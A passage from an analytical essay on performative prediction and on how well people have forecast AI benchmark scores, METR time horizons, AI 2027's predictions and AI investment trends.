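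Some jumps matter less than the one at the regulator's threshold, which moves the risk by 50 points. Votes come in whole numbers, so a predicted vote count may have no exactly self-consistent value, but a forecast that misses by one vote is good enough.

A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can escape the dilemma, at least in theory. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the response function can average over anything the forecaster is unsure about. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 20% and 40%. As the forecast rises from 20% to 40%, the chance of intervention, as far as the forecaster can tell, rises steadily from zero to one, and the average risk falls steadily from 60% to 10%. The average risk equals the forecast at about 31%, so a forecast of 31% is self-consistent given what the forecaster knows.

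The escape has two weaknesses. The feedback strength around that point is −2.5, so forecasts revised by simple trial and error would swing away from it. The actual risk is also always 10% or 60%, never 31%, depending on whether the regulator's threshold turns out to be lower or higher than the forecast.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

Economists worked on these questions for decades before machine-learning researchers took them up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded the field of performative prediction, which studies predictions that affect what they predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the field. The 2020 paper's main example is a bank that estimates how likely each applicant is to default on a loan. The bank charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make them more likely to default, so its original estimates turn out too low.

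They distinguish two things that a forecaster might aim for:

- A performatively stable forecast is the best available for the outcomes that it brings about. For a single probability and an honest scoring rule such as the Brier score, this is the same as a self-consistent forecast.
- A performatively optimal forecast has the best expected score of all possible forecasts, each scored on the outcomes that it would itself bring about.

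A rain forecaster can get a good score only by predicting the weather accurately. On a reflexive question, a forecaster can usually also get a good score by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and they use "learning" for predicting the world as it is.

For the accident in case 1, the expected Brier score is still p(1 − p) + (q − p)², but the true probability p now depends on the forecast q. The self-consistent forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.240. If the forecaster publishes 42.5% instead, the risk falls to 38.75%. The forecast is then wrong by almost 4 points, which adds 0.0014 to the score. But the event is also slightly easier to predict, because 38.75% is further from an even chance, and this lowers the score by 0.0027. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score, about 0.239, by publishing a forecast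 they know to be false.

The temptation to misreport can be much larger when forecasts are self-fulfilling. For the event with a 20% chance and an α of 0.5, the honest forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.16. A forecast of 0% lowers the true chance to 10% and has a better expected score of 0.10. A forecaster who wants to win a contest would therefore do better to forecast 0%, even while believing that the chance is 10%.

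Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. They also limited the damage. Under the Brier score, and with a smooth response function, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most

maximum feedback strength (ignoring its sign) × distance of the forecast from 50%

In case 1 this is 0.5 × 7.5 points, or 3.75 points, which is exactly the gap. With a feedback strength of 0.02, the gap could never exceed one point. They also modelled a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. When each trader has little weight, as in a large crowd, the market settles close to a self-consistent forecast.

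Perdomo and colleagues also worked out when repeated revision succeeds. In their setting, the forecaster fits a model to data, uses it, and refits it to the resulting data. This process converges on a single stable model if outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the penalty for errors is suitably smooth and curved. They showed that if any one of these assumptions fails, the revisions may never settle. For a single probability under the Brier score, their condition is that the feedback strength lies between −1 and 1, as in case 1. When feedback is weak, stable and optimal models lie close together, so it makes little difference which one the forecaster seeks.

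A stable, or self-consistent, forecast is much easier to check than an optimal one. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), one need only look at the outcomes that followed the forecast and see whether another forecast would have fitted them better. Confirming that a forecast is optimal requires knowing what would have happened under every alternative. The forecast's record therefore can't show whether a different forecast would have led to more predictable or safer outcomes.

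### Calibrated but uninformative

Case 3 has no stable forecast, and thresholds like the regulator's are common. School counsellors, for example, may give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be calibrated for any response function, including one with jumps, as long as the outcomes stay within fixed limits. The forecaster can even be calibrated within many subgroups at once.

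The method corrects for past errors. Before each new case, the forecaster considers a candidate forecast and looks up what happened after similar forecasts in similar cases. The candidate is too low if the events happened more often than predicted, and too high if they happened less often. The forecaster publishes the number at which these errors cancel out. Each round produces one forecasting rule, and after many rounds the forecaster starts picking one of these rules at random for each new case. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves it.

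The random choice is essential when the response function jumps. In case 3, forecasts just below 30% turn out far too low and forecasts just above it far too high, so the numbers at which errors cancel crowd around the threshold. The forecaster ends up just below 30% in 40% of cases and just above it in the other 60%. The regulator acts in 60% of cases, and the event happens with a frequency of

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%

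All the forecasts are about 30%, and the event happens 30% of the time. On a calibration chart that groups forecasts to the nearest percentage point, this forecaster looks perfect. But the risk is 60% in some cases and 10% in the rest, and a reader who sees "about 30%" each time can't tell which kind of case it is. Of the Brier score's three parts, calibration error and resolution are both zero.

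A reader who sees the decimals could predict the risk better, since 29.9% would mean a 60% risk and 30.1% would mean a 10% risk. To that reader, the forecasts would no longer look calibrated. Perdomo's guarantee covers only checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically.

The table compares this forecaster with three stubborn ones who never change their number. It assumes 100 cases.

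| Published forecast | Cases where the regulator acts | Expected events | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 60 | 0.49 |
| Always 60% | 100 | 10 | 0.34 |
| Just below 30% in 40 cases, just above in 60 | 60 | 30 | 0.21 |
| Always 30% | 100 | 10 | 0.13 |

The constant forecast of exactly 30% is the performatively optimal one. It overstates the remaining risk threefold, which any calibration test will detect, but it still gets a better Brier score than the calibrated forecaster and leads to a third as many accidents. No score measures whether the regulator's interventions are worth their cost.

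Perdomo's own example is more extreme. The true probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher ones. A forecaster who says 50% half the time and a very slightly higher number the other half is almost perfectly calibrated, but the outcomes are about as unpredictable as they can be. The Brier score is about 0.25, the same as for someone who says 50% about everything, and the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always saying 0% would push the true probability down to 1% and score 0.01, and always saying 100% would do just as well.

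This answers Morgenstern. People can make honest, calibrated forecasts of events that the forecasts influence, but calibration alone is a weak test of such forecasts. The method also needs a long run of similar cases in which people keep reacting in the same way. But reactions can change. For example, a regulator that noticed all its forecasts were close to its threshold would probably stop relying on them. A one-off event has no run of similar cases. In case 3, it would be useful to publish two conditional forecasts, 60% without intervention and 10% with it.

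### Estimating feedback strength

Forecasters don't know the exact response function for a real question, but they can often estimate it roughly by asking who will see the forecast, whether those people can act before the outcome, in which direction they will push it, and how far.

Only readers with some power over the outcome count, and how far they trust the forecaster matters too, as the accident example showed.

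A short forecast horizon can remove almost all of the feedback. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* mentions a group of Covid-19 forecasters who kept to short horizons because new public health measures would hardly affect case numbers within that time. The relevant delay is the time between a forecast's publication and the point when people's actions take effect. A government may react to a forecast within a week and still need two years to change anything.

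In Palacio-Vera's model, whether a forecast fulfills or defeats itself depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and make forecasts self-fulfilling. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be full, and make forecasts self-defeating. In the model, a group with plenty of hermits settles on a single outcome, and a forecaster who could predict it privately can also predict it publicly, even without knowing how many people believe the forecast. In a group of trackers, a public forecast that had no basis beforehand can come true if everyone believes it.

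Guessing the direction of the effect without evidence is risky, because Simon's two effects are equally plausible. *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* tested both in a survey experiment and found that voters moved towards parties that were gaining in the polls, with no sign of sympathy votes for those that were losing. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that published studies disagree about how strong the two effects are. Polls are among the most closely studied public forecasts, so we should expect to know even less about how forecasts change the outcomes of most AI questions.

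To estimate the size, one can take each group of readers in turn and multiply how much the forecast changes its behaviour by how much that behaviour changes the probability. The sum over all groups is the feedback strength. Suppose that the public forecast of a major theft from an AI company this year stands at 20%. A respected forecaster thinks that the real risk is 40% as long as that number stands, and considers publishing a higher one. Some invented but reasonable figures for a forecast that is 10 points higher might be these:

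- There is a 25% chance that it persuades the company to buy protection that would lower the risk by 8 points. On average that takes off 2 points.
- There is a 10% chance that it attracts another group of thieves, who would raise the risk by 5 points. On average that adds 0.5 points.

The net effect is −1.5 points for every 10, so the feedback strength is −0.15. If the forecaster publishes 40%, the risk falls to 37%, which is also about the self-consistent forecast. The correction of under 3 points is smaller than the uncertainty in almost any estimate of this kind, so the forecaster could reasonably ignore it. At a feedback strength of −0.8, the self-consistent forecast would be about 31%, and ignoring the reaction would be a serious mistake.

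An average like this can hide a threshold. In case 3 the feedback strength is zero at every forecast except 30%, where the risk drops by 50 points. It therefore helps to know whether anyone in the audience has promised to act at a particular number, or has a rule with the same effect.

### One more forecast and the general expectation

A single forecast can have a tiny effect even when the question is highly reflexive. Suppose a chip factory needs commitments from suppliers and workers, who commit only if they expect it to open. Each extra point in the general expectation that it will open raises the true probability by 0.8 points. The general expectation is the average of forecasts from fifty equally respected analysts. If one analyst's forecast rises by 10 points, the average rises by 0.2 points and the probability by 0.16 points. That analyst's forecast therefore has a feedback strength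 of 0.016, compared with 0.8 for the general expectation.

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes a related distinction for prediction software, between the effect of putting a system into use and the effect of replacing it with an updated version. The first can be large even when the second is close to zero. Similarly, far more people would stay in a hurricane's path if nobody issued warnings, but one more television channel repeating the official forecast may not lead any more households to leave.

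The lone analyst can therefore treat the general expectation much like a meteorologist treats air pressure, as a fact that one more forecast won't change. But the analyst still has to predict how that expectation will move, and strong self-fulfilling feedback magnifies the effect of any news. Suppose a new tax credit would by itself add 2 points to the factory's chances. With feedback of 0.8, the resulting 2-point rise in expectations adds another 1.6 points, which raises expectations again. The total is 2 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 10 points. With self-defeating feedback of −0.5, the same tax credit would add only 1.3 points.

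Shared mistakes last longer for the same reason. If a false report makes all fifty analysts 10 points too optimistic, the factory's true chances rise by 8 points, and the analysts will seem nearly right. If they then revise their forecasts to match the new chances, the error shrinks by only a fifth with each round. Their agreement is poor evidence that they were right to begin with, since much of what they observe is the effect of their own forecasts.

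## Capability trends and benchmark scores

Next year's best score on a named benchmark looks like the most weather-like target in AI, and forecasts do seem to affect such scores very little. But people have predicted them badly, except over short periods.

### Why one forecast hardly moves the trend

If a forecast of dangerous progress persuaded the leading AI company to stop work for six months, progress in the world's best score would be delayed only by as long as the runner-up trails the leader. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, put the lead among the top US companies at zero to two months.

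FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reports that the best score on it rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That is about 6 points a month, so losing the leader could temporarily set the best score back by up to two months, or 12 points. A six-month halt by a developer with no rivals would set it back by 36 points. If a forecast has a 1% chance of stopping the leader, it lowers the best score by about a tenth of a point on average.

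The inputs to AI progress change slowly. Companies will train next year's models largely on chips they have already ordered, in data centres that took years to plan. A forecast published today comes too late to change much of that supply, but over five years, expectations of progress can attract investment in more chips and data centres.

### Four surprises from a 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the risks in question. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

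Four of the results concerned tests of AI. MATH contains competition problems for school students, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. The fourth was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

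| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results were far from independent, because they all reflected language models improving faster than people expected. The forecasters' error is therefore closer to one bad miss than to four. If the results had been independent, the odds of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 using the experts'.

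These people were not sceptical about technology in general either. They expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and machines to be capturing at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but not the usual baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute explains that these baselines suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did not beat "the trend continues", and there is only weak evidence that it beat "no change".

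### One year ahead

Forecasters did much better over a single year. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. The table takes the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* and adds the errors. The starting scores include those of o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

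| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | machine-learning research | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench | hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
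| FrontierMath | hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks, though only narrowly on SWE-Bench Verified. Scores were rising so fast that "no change" was easy to beat, and Epoch AI does not compare the median with a trend line.

AI Digest recruited this unusual group of respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who expected such machines later than 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as the rest, which suggests that enthusiasm about AI doesn't explain why the group did well in a year of fast progress.

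### METR's time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and they can't go above 100%. The research organisation METR proposed a measure without a ceiling, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful ones take. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in effect has the form

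log-odds of success = a − b × log(human time)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they are zero at 50%. The 50% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve reaches that point. An 80% horizon is much shorter. If each doubling in task length cut the log-odds by 0.6, a system with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

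A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes much faster than a person. Its success rate varies widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

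From 2019 to 2025 the longest time horizon doubled every 196 days, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) rounds to seven months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had fallen to 3.6 months by November 2026. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by then public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

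### A small error in the growth rate

If the doubling time stays constant, then

future horizon = current horizon × 2^(months ahead ÷ doubling time)

The doubling time sits in the exponent, so a small mistake in it hardly shows at first and then grows. Starting from one hour:

| Doubling time | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
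| 5 months | 2.3 hours | 5.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 hours | 10 hours | 102 hours |

If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, a forecast based on 4 months will be 11% too low after six months and 37% too low after two years. A forecast based on the long-run figure of 7 months will be too low by a factor of more than nine after two years.

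The same mistake looks smaller as an error in dates. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows a hundredfold in 24 months. The forecaster who assumed 4 months expects that growth to take 27 months, and being three months late is a small error for a two-year forecast. Assuming 7 months makes the forecast almost two years late. Whether a forecast was "way off" can therefore depend on whether the forecaster was predicting the horizon's length or the date it would reach a given length.

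The doubling time is fairly well measured. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A separate benchmark shows a similar pattern. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months, but a horizon of about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at about 12 hours.

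### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd compared forecasts from 2025 and earlier with what had happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Todd is a member of the panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, industry professionals, economists and policy think tank staff.

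- On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, and was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score was 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd's 23% for the end of 2026 was also well above the panel's averages. The best score had reached 53% a year before that date.
- Most of the panel expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April.
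- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.
- Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which is oddly lower than the 40% that AI Digest's respondents had already predicted for the end of 2025. Eight more months of evidence were evidently less useful than following the field closely or expecting the recent pace to continue.

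Todd's scorecard probably exaggerates how one-sided the errors were, because a year-end forecast can prove too low by July but can't prove too high until December. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out too high. The earlier AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem, and its median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was also far too low, at $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion.

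The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

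An earlier survey in the same series showed how easily such dates shift. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform people at every task. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before. The wording of the question made an even bigger difference. Researchers asked to name the year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away.

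The panel's eighth wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), repeated a question from summer 2025 and asked members for new forecasts of METR's horizon. Those forecasts will be a fairer test of whether people have learned from the faster trend, because the members made them after seeing it.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, though their median dates were later. They included many numbers so that people could check the story.

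In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, several of whose members wrote *AI 2027*, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario places six months after publication would happen after about nine. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-Bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's, although it judged the scenario's account of Chinese policy in mid-2026 less accurate.

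The group graded its own predictions, and the grades depend on the method used. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February figure from about 65% to 75%. METR's 80% horizon was at 104% of the pace of one trajectory from the group's model, but only 66% of the pace of the one in its published graph, which contained an error. A story also gives no probabilities, so nobody can compute its Brier score or check its calibration.

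Still, a story that many readers dismissed as hype came closer than the panel's typical member. It did so partly by assuming that growth would speed up, and that assumption is hard to control. In one version of the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4.5 months. All the doublings together then take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

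so the horizon becomes infinite after less than four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or a millionth of a second. The August update lists disagreement over this acceleration as a major weakness of forecasts based on time horizons.

### Badly forecast without being reflexive

All of these misses can be explained without feedback. Self-fulfilling feedback pulls the outcome towards the forecast, so it would have made the errors smaller. Self-defeating feedback could have made them larger if low forecasts had spurred developers to work harder, and a test reputed to be impossible may attract some developers. But it's hard to believe that this effect raised FrontierMath scores from 40% to 94% in nine months.

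Todd has a simpler explanation. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one, but the faster growth continued. Todd also underestimated how much scores accelerate from a low base, where going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards.

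A target can therefore be almost unaffected by forecasts and still be badly forecast, as hurricane tracks were before satellites. AI forecasters also have less to learn from than meteorologists do. The National Hurricane Center has scored forecasts of hundreds of storms, whereas nearly all the AI questions above are about the same event, the acceleration that began around 2024. A forecaster who bet on that acceleration looks very good on every benchmark at once. That person may have understood something or may just be optimistic, and no one can tell which until the pace changes.

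### When developers aim at the test

Benchmark scores are less weather-like than the capabilities they measure because developers can target a particular test. Epoch AI notes that many companies tune their models for SWE-Bench Verified and that some employees' job is to raise the score. A forecasting contest that makes a benchmark more prominent could slightly increase that effort, so the feedback strength for scores is probably small and positive. Some AI Digest respondents tried to account for the tuning, and the median forecast for SWE-Bench Verified was too high.

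Developers also control much of what gets reported. Many respondents expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, since skill at hacking would attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this expectation is one reason they underestimated the result. Respondents were also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for AI persuasion. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question was never resolved.

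The bigger problem is that an accurate forecast of test results may not predict anything else well. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' figures. METR found similar limits when it had AI models design new evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

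The units of AI capability measures are also misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same amount of warming. If so, forecasters can predict a trend correctly without anyone knowing how much better the systems have become.

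### When the test runs out

Scores rise more slowly as they approach a test's ceiling. With FrontierMath at 94%, a forecast of "no change" can be at most 6 points too low, so the benchmark is almost useless for testing either forecasters or AI. The real ceiling may also be below 100%. All the models that Epoch AI has run on SWE-Bench Verified have solved only 87% of the problems between them, just below the median forecast of 88%.

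Time horizons have no ceiling in principle, but METR needs tasks long enough to measure them. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. Weather forecasts are scored in fixed units, but when METR introduces harder tasks, a forecast made about the old tasks has to be scored on the new ones, which may give the same model a different horizon.

### AI that speeds up AI research

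The trend may also change because AI now does some of the work of improving AI. Newsroom America describes a November 2026 METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. This feedback would operate even if nobody published a forecast, so it resembles the growth of small errors in the atmosphere more than a bank run.

It does make long forecasts fragile, as a simple model in the AI Futures Project's August update shows. The model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. It estimates when uplift will reach 20, the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI:

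months to go = doubling time × log₂(19 ÷ (current uplift − 1))

Disagreement about how useful AI is to programmers today moves the date by years. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of 5 months, which give 21 months. A survey of Anthropic's staff suggests an uplift of 4 and, after a correction, a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which give 9 months. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for uplift, 1.04, gives 44 months with a 5-month doubling time.

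A forecast that AI will soon automate its own development is reflexive because it might lead a government to intervene. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which separates the engineering question from the political one. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score those forecasts directly.

### Skill against which trend?

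How accurate a forecast seems can depend heavily on the baseline used to judge it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who has since joined METR, expected the longest 50% horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. The best model then had a horizon of around five hours. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at 12 hours, and in March Cotra published *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By late November the longest horizon was 27 hours, so the January forecast looked fairly accurate after all.

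Cotra's forecast was better than the long-run trend. Starting from five hours, doubling every 196 days gives 15 to 18 hours by late November, depending on whether the count starts at her forecast or at the model's release seven weeks earlier. But doubling every 135 days, the rate Greenblatt had measured in 2025, gives 25 to 32 hours, which anyone could have calculated. Even this comparison is uncertain, because METR had changed its tasks and the margin of error around the 27-hour estimate easily covers both trends. The 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

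The best evidence of skill therefore covers only named benchmarks a year ahead, where people who follow AI closely have predicted scores much better than a forecast of "no change" would have. They have yet to show that they can beat a line through the most recent data. About three years ahead, superforecasters and experts both gave low odds to what happened, and the superforecasters' odds were much lower. For open problems in mathematics, the researchers' median forecast seems to have been almost three decades too late. A reader who wants to predict next year's benchmark scores should probably start with the recent trend and ask any expert who departs from it what they know that suggests the pace will change.

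## Investment, share prices and hiring

Forecasts can have little effect on next year's benchmark scores, but over several years they can affect how much money goes into AI. Investors who expect powerful AI give more capital to companies, which spend it on chips and researchers, and the predicted systems arrive sooner. Early results then make the next optimistic forecast easier to believe.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centres for AI. Capital spending is money for lasting assets such as buildings and computers. The totals include some assets that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

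| Year | Capital spending of the five companies | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% |

The 2026 forecast equals about 2.4% of US economic output. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% during the boom of the late 1990s.

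### Moore's law as a target

The chip industry has already been through a loop of this kind. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed his forecast to every two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this observation, known as Moore's law, became a shared plan. The US industry association used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments could plan their research and spending around the same dates. Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

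Shared dates help because no company makes an advanced chip alone. If the firm that builds the printing machines expects the next generation in two years and the firm that supplies the chemicals expects it in four, the machines will stand idle for two years. If both firms believe the same date, they can avoid that delay. A shared date can't remove physical or budget limits, and nobody can observe how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps.

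Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review was produced for RAND, a US research organisation, and language models drafted most of the text before people checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They add that either kind might provoke regulation that changes the course of events, but they don't estimate the size of any of these effects.

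The comparison with Moore's law is limited because Moore's law gave suppliers a number and a date, while forecasters of AGI agree on neither. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A maker of cooling equipment can't plan around dates that far apart, but it can plan for Microsoft's orders for 2027. The spending plans of large companies are therefore probably a closer counterpart to the old roadmaps than AGI dates are.

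### The charge against *AI 2027*

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that *AI 2027* makes its own scenario more likely. Huang says it relies on its writers' forecasting credentials and a smooth story, which make the outcome seem inevitable and hide the points where people could change it. Huang compares this with venture capital, where hype about a company attracts money that then helps the company win its market.

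According to Huang, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the writers didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to influence events that much either. They planned to publish policy recommendations later, which would make more sense to people who had seen where the world was heading by default. Huang thinks Kokotajlo probably underrates his influence.

Kokotajlo's reply puts him in the position of one analyst among fifty, whose forecast hardly matters even when the general expectation matters a great deal. The dates partly support him. Capital spending at the five companies rose by 51% in 2024, before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so the scenario can't have caused the boom, though it may have added to it. The reply's weakness is that one head of government or large investor who took the scenario seriously could matter more than a million other readers.

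Company leaders are more likely to influence what they forecast. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the industry's spending on infrastructure to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", as Wachter and Wachter report. Anthropic depends on investors who read such forecasts, and it has committed to using five gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips, so the forecast partly describes its plans. Alphabet's announcement that it will spend up to $185 billion in a year is hardly a forecast, because the company can make the number come true by signing the contracts.

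### How much sooner?

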